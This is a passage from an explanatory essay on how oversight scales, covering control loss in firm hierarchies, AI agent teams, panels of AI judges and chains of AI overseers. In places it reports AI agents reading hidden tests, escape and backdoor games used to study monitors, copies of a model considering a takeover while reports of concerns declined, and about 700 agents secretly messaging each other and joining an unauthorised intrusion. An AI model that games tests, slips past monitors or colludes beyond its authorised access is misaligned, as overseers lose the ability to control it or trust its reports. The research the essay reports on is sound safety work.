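| 5 | 10,000 | 66% | 62,600 | 550,400 |
| 6 | 100,000 | 59% | −689,400 | 5,500,800 |

When losses compound, the best firm size is 10,000 workers if control is 0.9 and a billion if it is 0.95. The model gives a reason for a limit to exist, but it is little use for estimating that limit unless somebody can measure control very precisely.

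Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn go further than Williamson. They simulated how the quality of communication changes over time and concluded that every organisation eventually reaches a point where the people at the top can no longer tell what is wrong. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulates three remedies, which are mentoring, a second parallel hierarchy and closer ties between managers and their subordinates, in organisations with three to eleven levels. If each step down preserves 90% of the top manager's intent, a three-level organisation would keep 81% of it and an eleven-level one 35%, so a remedy could recover far more in the tallest organisations.

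### Why the loss might not compound

In *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, Calvo and Wellisz (1978) replied that a firm's optimum size depends on how supervision works. In their model, supervisors check at random whether people are working, and the firm withholds pay for any time it knows they spent slacking. An owner who does all the checking herself can't expand for long, because each new worker lowers everyone's chance of being checked.

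She can instead hire supervisors and check them too. If they get the same pay and the same chance of being checked as her workers did, they will work equally hard, and so will the people they supervise. A supervisor who works only 90% of the week does less checking, but the firm can make up for this by giving each supervisor slightly fewer people to watch. Slacking therefore doesn't multiply from one level to the next. Each new level adds to profit, as the last column of the table shows, and the firm can grow without limit.

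The argument fails if employees know when someone is watching, because they work only at those times. Each hour of work then takes an hour of supervision, which takes an hour of supervision by somebody higher up, and so on up to the owner. The owner's working hours therefore limit how much the firm can do. Unannounced checks remove this limit by giving people a reason to work when nobody is looking.

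Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject Calvo and Wellisz's result, citing a 1981 article by Camacho and White as a mathematical refutation. Mookherjee (2009), in *Incentives in Hierarchies*, accepts it and describes later models in which it holds even though nobody can observe supervisors' effort directly. The disagreement is partly about two different losses, one from slacking and the other from garbled information. Random checks can make a supervisor work harder, but they won't stop her misunderstanding a message, and Calvo and Wellisz assume that supervisors report what they find accurately. Their model is therefore a good argument against the claim that slacking limits the size of firms, but a much weaker argument against Williamson's claim about garbled information.

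### Choosing the number of layers

In *Incentives and Loss of Control in an Optimal Hierarchy*, Qian (1994) combines the two approaches and lets the firm choose its spans, wages and number of tiers together. In the model, an employee caught slacking gets no pay. If her supervisor watches s people, her chance of a check is 1/s, so slacking costs her 1/s of her wage on average. To make her work, the firm has to pay at least s times the burden of the effort, so doubling the span doubles the wage.

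Adding a tier lets the firm give each supervisor fewer people to oversee and pay everyone less. But Qian also assumes that each tier's effort multiplies the firm's output, so an extra tier that works at less than full effort reduces output.

Suppose a firm has 64 workers who could each produce 200 a day. Everyone below the owner works at 90% of full effort, which is a burden of 10 to each of them.

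| Span | Tiers below the owner | Employees | Wage each | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 | 64 | 640 | 11,520 | −29,440 |
| 8 | 2 | 72 | 80 | 10,368 | 4,608 |
| 4 | 3 | 84 | 40 | 9,331 | 5,971 |
| 2 | 6 | 126 | 20 | 6,802 | 4,282 |

Three tiers with a span of four are the best of these arrangements. The example holds effort fixed, whereas in Qian's model it varies between tiers. At the optimum, people nearer the top work harder and earn more, which makes sense because one top manager's effort affects the whole firm's output, while the firm pays only one wage for it.

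Qian's limit on firm size comes from assuming that a supervisor's slacking reduces output beyond its effect on the people she supervises, and Mookherjee objects that Qian never explains why it should. If employees can only work fully or not at all, the firm in Qian's model can also grow without limit. *Organizational Diseconomies of Scale* (McAfee and McMillan, 1990) derives a limit from private information instead. Managers who know more than the owner about what the firm can do can keep some of the gains, and the resulting inefficiency depends on the length of the hierarchy. Mookherjee concludes that economists still have no workable model of what determines the size of firms.

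### How many agents one supervisor can watch

A tree also needs a span, and wider spans mean fewer layers. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) models one limit on the span, the possibility that larger teams are harder to measure. In the model, a designer pays each of N agents a bonus based on a single noisy measurement of the team's total effort. N is the number of agents being watched, while n is still the number of overseers.

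The agents dislike variation in their pay. Ray suggests that this could apply to AI agents as well as people, since a very low payment might leave an agent with no budget and force it to shut down. As the team grows, the measurement gets noisier, so the bonus depends more on chance. The designer therefore offers a smaller bonus, and each agent puts in less effort.

Let the variance of the measurement error be σ² × A × N^g. Profit is then proportional to

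N / (1 + r·c·σ²·A·N^g),

and the best team size is

N* = (1 / ((g − 1)·A·r·c·σ²))^(1/g).

The symbols mean the following:

- r is how strongly the agents dislike risk.
- c is how costly effort is to them.
- σ² is the basic amount of noise in the measurement.
- A sets the scale of the noise for a team of a given size.
- g is how fast the noise grows with the team, and has to be greater than 1.

If g = 2, A = 1 and r·c·σ² = 0.04, the best team size is the square root of 1/0.04, or five. A team of three would earn 88% as much profit as a team of five, and a team of ten would earn 80%. If σ² were four times as large, the best size would fall to 2.5, but the best bonus would stay the same, at half the value of the effort it rewards. Ray's main conclusion is that a designer facing more noise should change the size of the team, not the bonus.

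The result depends on noise growing faster than the team, which Ray assumes but does not measure. If the designer added up separate measurements of each agent and their errors were independent, the variance would grow only in proportion to N (g = 1), so profit would keep rising as the team grew and there would be no best size. Correlated errors could push g towards 2, for the same reason that they reduce the value of a large panel of experts. A supervisor might therefore do better with a small team if she misjudges all her agents in the same way, but might not if her mistakes are unrelated.

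The formula applies to a fixed measuring system. Ray also considers a paid supervisor who can reduce the noise by putting more resources into monitoring. Better supervisors can manage larger teams, and with noise of this form, hiring one is worthwhile only if the best team is larger with her than without her. *Monitoring Teams (2024)* models a firm that must decide how to assign people to several monitored teams. It looks for incentives that leave agents no reason to slack, whatever they expect of each other, and finds that the best teams are equal in size.

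All of this concerns how many agents one supervisor should watch, not how many supervisors one agent should have. For example, a best team size of five does not imply that one clerk should have five supervisors.

### Flatter firms

Many firms have recently removed layers. Harter's *Span of Control* reports Gallup surveys in which the average number of people reporting to a US manager rose from 10.9 in 2024 to 12.1 in 2025. A minority of very large teams accounts for the high average, and the median stayed at five or six. About 13% of managers have 25 or more people under them. *Can firms oversee more workers with fewer managers?*, published by IZA World of Labor, reports that the number of people reporting to the CEO in US firms doubled between 1986 and 2008. It also concludes that no single number of workers per manager suits every firm. More knowledgeable workers, for instance, need less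 of a manager's time.

Removing a layer shortens the chain but widens the spans. If the firm with 10,000 workers cut its five levels to four, its span would have to rise from ten to about 21.5. With control still at 0.9 per step, 73% of the top manager's intent would reach the workers instead of 66%. But managers with more subordinates have less time for each. If the loss at each step (measured by the logarithm of control) grew in proportion to the span, only 51% would get through. In an extended version of his model, Williamson made the loss grow with the square of the span, which would let only 23% through.

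Evidence from airlines supports keeping spans narrow. *Supervisory Span, Relational Coordination and Flight Departure Performance* found that flight departures went better where supervisors had fewer people under them, because those people coordinated better with each other. Williamson's model leaves out this benefit of better coordination among workers.

By contrast, Gallup found that about seven in ten employees who strongly agreed that they had received meaningful feedback in the past week were engaged in their work, whatever the size of their team. Among the rest, one in four were engaged. Harter concludes that feedback matters more than the number of people reporting to a manager. However, Gallup sells tools for selecting managers, and happier employees may simply remember their feedback more fondly.

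Team size also affects how much feedback a manager can give. Harter suggests 15 to 30 minutes a week for each person, which takes 1.5 to 3 hours for six people and about 6 to 12.5 hours for 25. The median manager spends 40% of her time on her own work, leaving about 24 hours of a 40-hour week for everything else. Fortune (2026) warns that coaching for people early in their careers is the first thing to suffer when a manager has twelve people instead of six.

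These findings concern engagement, coaching and flight punctuality. They don't show whether managers with wide spans miss more faults or how much information firms lose at each layer, so they can't determine which version of Williamson's model is most accurate.

### When a tree beats a flat group

For a small group watching one agent, a reporting tree may lose too much information to be worthwhile. In the example where each of the clerk's supervisors loses a tenth of her time for every colleague she coordinates with, five supervisors catch 83.2% of errors if they all talk to each other and 93.4% in a tree. But if a tenth of the errors caught in the tree drop out of the report before it reaches the person who can stop the payment, the tree's figure falls to 84.1%, barely better than the flat group's. With four supervisors and the same reporting loss, the flat group does better, at 82.1% compared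 with 80.2%.

If the report has to pass through two such layers, at most 81% of errors can reach the person who acts, however many supervisors the tree has. The flat group of five would always do better. If each supervisor can stop a payment herself, the company needs neither arrangement.

Yu (2018), in *The Price of Governance*, simulated a mixed arrangement in which agents learning to follow a common rule were divided into subgroups, each with a governor who shared information with other governors. The agents coordinated better than they did without governors, and with less communication than if a single governor had supervised everyone.

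A tree of supervisors is easier to justify when the main danger is slacking. Suppose two engineers check each other's work and earn a bonus if their reports agree. If one makes up her report, the other has no reason to do the work, because an honest report would match the made-up one no more often than a guess would. Each may slack because she expects the other to.

Ichihashi, Li and Zou (2026), in *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production*, show that a chain of authority can prevent this. The lead engineer first checks the person whose work is closest to her expertise. That person then has a reason to work regardless of what the others do, so the lead engineer can rely on that person's report to check the next person, and so on down the chain. This costs more than mutual checking, because the lead engineer can't use what people lower down know about those above them. It also tempts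 her to keep everyone's tasks too close to what she already understands. The model assumes that anyone who does the work reports accurately, so none of Williamson's losses occur in the chain.

A tree is more vulnerable to collusion because a worker with one supervisor has only one person to win over. Mookherjee describes a model by Jean Tirole in which a supervisor can hide evidence but not invent it, and a worker can bribe her to keep quiet. To prevent this, the firm has to reward supervisors for producing evidence and give workers less to gain from hiding it, which also gives them less reason to work hard. In a later model by Masatoshi Tsumagari, supervisors' areas overlap and the firm checks each supervisor's reports against her neighbours'. The firm can then grow wider instead of adding layers, and collusion doesn't limit its size.

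## Teams and panels of AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans and acts in several steps, such as searching the web or editing files. Agents exchange messages in seconds and don't get tired, so the limits that researchers have found in committees and firms might not apply to them. In most experiments, agents work on a shared task, such as writing a program, and spend much of their effort on coordination. Fewer experiments study AI systems that check other AI systems, where correlated errors reduce the benefit of adding checkers more than coordination does.

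### Teams on a fixed budget

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues tested 260 configurations, combining nine language models, five ways of organising agents and six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). The benchmarks ranged from financial analysis to planning in the video game Minecraft. A team had the same budget as a single agent, about 4,800 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning per attempt, so each message between its agents left fewer tokens for the task.

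| Arrangement | Reasoning turns per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Separate agents, answers joined at the end | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Agents who debate as equals | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Agents under a coordinator | 27.7 | 46.3% |
| Coordinator, plus direct talk between agents | 44.3 | 45.2% |

On average, the extra turns brought almost no benefit. Talking more also created new mistakes, such as misread messages and clashing assignments. The rate of these mistakes was 1.8% under a coordinator and 12.4% when the agents also talked among themselves.

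The results behind these averages varied widely by task. In financial analysis, teams under a coordinator scored 81% higher than a single agent, because one agent could read official filings while others followed the news and the company's operations. In the Minecraft task, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent. A single agent could craft a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting, whereas a team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory, which every agent could already see.

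Kim and colleagues found that the number of turns grew roughly as the number of agents raised to the power of 1.72. A lone agent could use about 670 tokens per turn, while an agent in a coordinated team could use about 170. If this trend continued, an agent in a team of ten would have about 30 tokens per turn. They conclude that on a fixed budget, each agent's reasoning becomes too limited beyond three or four agents.

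That limit depends on the budget, and the curve behind it doesn't separate the effect of team size from that of team structure. Three agents took 11 turns when they worked separately and 26 when they debated. In a further test of one to nine agents, teams of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. Developers with more computing power also use far larger groups. According to Zarov and colleagues, OpenAI ran around 10,000 agents at once in the group that produced its final proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow.

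Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to do harm when a single agent already solved more than 45% of the tasks. Extra overseers likewise tend to do harm when the first is already good, because a good overseer leaves little for a colleague to find. The 45% rule held in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark used to check it. However, the statistical link between a strong single agent and losses from adding more was no longer clear once the analysis accounted for having only six benchmarks.

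### Brooks's law for coding agents

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) opens with Brooks's law and finds that agent teams have problems already known from networks of computers. Messages take up capacity, agents overwrite or contradict each other's work, and everyone waits for the slowest member.

In *When Agents Coordinate*, Destefanis and Aste (2026) logged every message in 1,902 runs by teams of up to sixteen coding agents. In one task, each agent held part of a program's specification. In the other, each agent wrote one or more steps in a chain of calculations. All the agents were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6.

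In teams of up to eight agents on the chain task, the number of messages grew almost as fast as the number of pairs. When the researchers lengthened the chain so that larger teams still had enough to do, sixteen agents sent 47 messages per run, the same number as eight agents. If messages had grown in proportion to the number of pairs, sixteen agents would have sent about 200.

The larger teams had switched from writing to individual colleagues to addressing the whole team, which reduces writing but not reading. If every agent reads every message sent to the team, eight agents read about 120 messages in total and sixteen read about 520, so the amount of reading grew about fourfold when the team doubled. The switch may still be worthwhile, because a language model usually needs less compute to read than to write.

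More agents can also create more boundaries where work goes wrong. An eight-step invoicing program passed its tests in nine of ten runs with two agents, and in nine of ten with four. With eight agents, one for each step, it failed all ten. Every failure occurred because the same two neighbouring steps differed on whether to round the figures at each step or only at the end. The eight-agent teams discussed rounding in every run but never settled it. In the smaller teams, a single agent had written both steps.

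Team size alone can't explain this, because sixteen agents passed all 20 runs of a sixteen-step program when they could choose how to share files. Naming one agent as coordinator brought no reliable improvement. Agents without enough to do also added messages. When eight agents worked on a four-part specification, the four with no part sent 62% of the messages, mostly because they had to ask the others for everything.

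The pass rates in the main experiment may be too high, because the agents searched for the hidden tests and could sometimes read them. Destefanis and Aste repeated the most important comparisons with the tests inaccessible to the agents. The agents still searched for them in four-fifths of runs, and a named coordinator still made no reliable difference.

Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had teams of one to 32 agents build eight web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest at about eight agents, which they call the empirical optimum, but total token use kept rising with team size. If a team of n agents used 64 + n² thousand tokens, for example, the average would be lowest at eight agents, with 16,000 each, but the team would use 128,000 in total, compared with 65,000 for a lone agent. The optimum is the point where the growing token use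 of a larger team starts to outweigh the advantage of spreading fixed work over more agents, and it isn't evidence that eight agents build better software than four.

Both experiments compare teams that started at full size, so they don't measure the burden of training newcomers, which is half of Brooks's explanation. Larger teams can still save time. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), six agents planning routes for robots searched about twice as fast as one agent in the median case.

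AI agents may also change the best size for a human team. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a team in which each person directs AI agents. Better agents let each person produce more, which gives everyone else more to integrate, so the best human team shrinks. This is a prediction rather than an experimental result. The model also assumes that a fixed share of decisions needs a person to specify or check them. In one simulation, better agents cut human effort per decision by more than half, but a task twice as long still took twice the effort. If the assumption holds, human overseers who check a growing volume of AI output will need more time or more colleagues even if the agents improve.

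### Agents that learn to organise

Unlike the agents in those experiments, the agents in Zarov and colleagues' organisations were specially trained in teamwork, and the training rewarded all of them for the shared result. The reporting-tree formula also fitted their coordination time better than the all-to-all formula on tasks outside the training set. On these tasks, coordination took 28% of the time in organisations of up to four specialists and 34% in those of up to eight, close to the 30% recorded in training with eight.

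Some coordination helped. Among attempts at the same task, those with very little coordination and those with a great deal both scored below average. Small teams did best when they spent 5–15% of their time coordinating, and large teams did best at 15–20%, so teams of eight were probably coordinating too much.

Doubling the number of specialists produced about a third more code. The increase was 58% on open-ended tasks and 24% on tasks with a fixed specification. These figures leave out the chief executive, who also does some of the work, so they exaggerate how quickly returns diminish. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful output.

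Much of the benefit came from extra computation rather than teamwork. A single agent given as many thinking tokens as the whole organisation achieved about four-fifths of the gain. Eight agents working separately, with a program to select the best answer, did about as well as the organisation. The organisation's main advantage was speed, since it took about a third of the single agent's time.

Training did matter, though. The trained model scored higher as an organisation than alone on 12 of 16 benchmarks, while two other models each scored lower in the same arrangement on 12 of the 16. With training, the share of organisations in which at least one member reviewed a colleague's work also rose from 40% to 67%. Zarov and colleagues did not measure how many faults each additional reviewer caught.

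### Chains of AI overseers

If an AI system is much more capable than any trusted overseer, one proposal is to supervise it in stages. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often such a chain would work. Every step must succeed, so adding steps creates more chances to fail, much as extra layers in a firm lose more of the top manager's intent. But adding steps also narrows the capability gap between each overseer and the model it oversees.

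Engels and colleagues model each step as a game between an overseer and a system that tries to escape its control. They rate both sides with Elo scores, as in chess. An overseer that trails by d points wins with probability 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)), which is 50% when the two are level and 9% when it trails by 400 points.

In the simplest case, a point of general ability is worth a point in the game to both sides. Let Δ be the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final system. Let a be the overseer's head start, meaning its advantage in the game when both sides are equally able. A chain of k equal steps leaves each overseer trailing by Δ/k − a, so the whole chain succeeds with probability

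P(k) = [1 / (1 + 10^((Δ/k − a)/400))]^k.

The table gives the result for a gap of 800 points.

| Steps | No head start | Head start of 400 | Head start of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.1% | 24.0% |
| 2 | 0.8% | 25.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 0.6% | 31.9% | 66.3% |
| 4 | 0.3% | 33.3% | 68.3% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 32.6% | 68.2% |
| 8 | Under 0.1% | 27.0% | 64.6% |
| 20 | Under 0.1% | 9.3% | 45.8% |

With a head start, four steps are best. Without one, a single step is best, but it almost always fails.

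When each step is very likely to succeed, the chance that a chain of k steps fails is close to k × 10^((Δ/k − a)/400), where Δ is the total gap in points and a is the overseer's head start. Adding steps raises the first factor and lowers the second, and the product is smallest at k = Δ × ln 10 / 400. That is one step for about every 174 points, or 4.6 steps for a gap of 800. This value of k doesn't depend on a, so a better overseer makes the chain safer without changing its best length by much.

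Engels and colleagues estimated the ratings from four games between language models. They then calculated how often the best chain would succeed if the final system were 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance that the chain succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers find the one hidden enemy among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge hears two models argue opposite sides and picks the correct one | 51.7% |
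| Backdoor Code | An inspector spots a flaw that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor stops a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right in half of all debates, so even the best of these results is close to useless. In Backdoor Code, greater general ability helped the attacker more than the inspector. Two steps were therefore best only for intermediate gaps, and one step was best for larger gaps.

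These are calculations from single games, not trials of complete chains. In a real chain, an error at one step could make later errors more likely. Engels and colleagues also told the models to misbehave, and a system that misbehaved without being told to might act differently.

Each overseer in a chain watches a different system, so a longer chain does not put more overseers on the same agent. The Mafia game always had five villagers, so its results can't show whether a sixth would help. But a chain could have more than one overseer at each step. With a head start of 400 points and four steps, each overseer in the table succeeds 76% of the time. If each step had two overseers who erred independently, and either could stop the escape alone, the chain's chance of success would rise from 33% to 79%. However, two AI overseers might not err independently.

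### Panels of AI judges

Developers often use one language model to grade another's output, and some take a majority vote of several models. The table compares Kohli's panel of nine judges from seven makers with the panel's best single judge on four tests.

| Test | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Expected from nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| How two sentences relate, main dataset | 71.8% | 72.0% | 94.0% |
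| How two sentences relate, second dataset | 84.2% | 77.7% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation fits a story | 91.2% | 88.7% | 96.3% |
| Which of two AI answers is better | 95.5% | 92.7% | 99.5% |

The panel was clearly worse than its best member on three tests and level with it on the fourth. But a developer may not know in advance which judge is best. On the main dataset, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel beat a randomly chosen judge by 4.5 percentage points on average.

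Nearly all of the gain in independent information comes from the first few judges. Three judges were worth about 1.7 independent votes, five about 2.0 and nine about 2.2. With the same average correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.6.

Adding a judge could lower the panel's accuracy. Removing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro raised accuracy from 72.0% to 73.3%, and removing any one of five other judges also raised it at least slightly. Returns were negative even without a coordination cost. The extra votes mostly repeated other judges' mistakes.

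Choosing judges from different makers hardly reduced the correlation between their errors. On the main dataset, the average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same maker and 0.39 between models from different makers. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different makers, and Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini had the highest correlation, at 0.60. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven makers was equivalent to only 1.9 independent votes.

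*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that sharing a developer or an underlying design had a larger effect than Kohli did. The results may differ partly because Kohli measured whether two models erred on the same items, whereas the other study measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both erred. According to Kohli, that study covered more than 350 models, and on some benchmarks the rate was 60%. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time.

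*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* also found that more accurate models shared more errors. A developer who replaces weak judges with strong ones may therefore end up with a less varied panel.

Even adding a different type of judge may not help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, another kind of AI judge, at scoring work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, and combining the two kinds brought only small gains. Both tended to give lower marks than human raters. The raters may have been following unwritten conventions, in which case clearer criteria might help more than another judge.

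Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are worth four to six independent votes on the same sentence tests, about twice as many as the AI panel. But the right answer in those tests is whatever most of 100 people chose. Mistakes that most people make therefore count as correct, which favours the human panels.

Asking the judges to reason step by step made matters worse. Their errors became more correlated, and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%.

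Correlated judges look more useful if one correct report is enough. At least one of the nine judges was right on 94.9% of items in the main dataset, but at least one was wrong on 71%. A company that acted on every objection would catch many more errors than one that followed the majority vote, but it would need another way to tell good objections from bad ones.

### The case for copies

Imas and colleagues argue that AI agents might escape the limits on human teams. People have limited attention, lose information when they hand work over, and have their own careers to consider. Copies of one model have the same parameters, and they could pass on their entire working state instead of a summary and pursue the same objective.

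In one model of firms, the best size depends strongly on coordination ability, y. It equals 1.75/(1 − y) − 1, so it rises from six members at y = 0.75 to 34 at y = 0.95, and the limit disappears once y reaches 1. Making the members more skilled at their individual tasks increases output but does not change the best size.

Imas and colleagues don't claim that today's agents have reached this point. They cite research in which teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and estimates that adding agents yields roughly half the gain of letting one agent think longer. They also cite the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who attributes less than 10% of recent breakthroughs to coordination between agents.

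The experiments on coding agents also count against the idea that copying is enough. The eight agents that couldn't agree on rounding were copies of one model, as were the members of Zarov and colleagues' organisations. Those organisations still spent 30% of their time on coordination when they had eight specialists. In both cases the agents mostly exchanged text and files rather than their complete working state, so neither experiment tests the strongest version of the argument. The success of Zarov and colleagues' training does suggest that y can rise.

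Copies of a model don't automatically share an objective either. Zarov and colleagues had copies of their model play a game in which each player chooses how much to contribute to a common fund. At one stage of training, the copies gave 81% of what they had, but this later fell to 31% and recovered to only about half. When players could punish each other, contributions stayed at 94% or more throughout. The copies learned to free-ride when nothing enforced cooperation, even though the training had rewarded every agent for the group's success.

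### What copies would miss

Imas and colleagues note that copies of a model overlap in their strengths and weaknesses. They also cite research in which varied teams beat teams of the best individual problem solvers, because the best solvers shared blind spots. In their model, such overlap is a reason for people with different skills to work together. It could be a more serious problem for overseers, because an extra overseer is useful mainly for catching what the others miss.

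Suppose the company with the clerk replaces its supervisors with copies of a program. Like a human supervisor, one copy catches half of the errors. But every copy misses the same 40% of errors, because the program classifies them as normal. Each copy catches five-sixths of the rest. Two copies together would catch 58% of all errors and three would catch just under 60%, but adding more copies could never raise the total above 60%.

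The copies spend no time coordinating, but two human supervisors who each lost a tenth of their time to coordination would still do better, catching 69.8% if their mistakes were independent. Adding just one of these supervisors, working alone and so losing no time to coordination, to a single copy would raise the share caught from 50% to 75%.

The correlation between the copies' misses in this example is 0.67, slightly above the highest in Kohli's panel. That panel contained no two copies of the same model, so it can't show whether 0.67 is realistic. Still, the correlations between different models were high enough that it would be surprising if those between identical copies were much lower.

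Training can also change every copy at once. Zarov and colleagues tested groups of eight agents in a scenario where they could take control away from a human committee. No agent took control. Early in training, at least one agent in every group reported a concern to an independent inspector. Later, at most 7% of groups had an agent that reported a concern, although most groups still contained agents that had considered the takeover in their reasoning. Reporting also collapsed in a cyberattack scenario, but in a scenario about a falsified safety report it fell and then largely recovered.

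The researchers suggest that reporting declined because nothing in training rewarded it, though they didn't test this. Whatever the cause, eight possible reporters gave little protection because all eight had the same training.

Easy communication can also spread mistakes. Imas and colleagues describe a July 2026 security test in which about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. They came to share false beliefs about how the test would be graded, and 700 of them took part in an unauthorised intrusion into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

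Mixing models might reduce shared blind spots, but it can make a team worse at its task. When Kim and colleagues put different models under one coordinator, the teams scored an average of 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model. Among agents that debated as equals, mixing raised scores by two points, mostly because of the stronger model. Overseers that check separately don't have to work together, so mixing models should hurt their performance less.

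Copies might also become less alike if each had different instructions or evidence. Kohli reworded the instructions and found almost no effect on the correlation, but gave all nine judges the same new wording. A better test would give each copy a different part of the record to examine, or a different kind of fault to look for, and count how many more faults the group caught.
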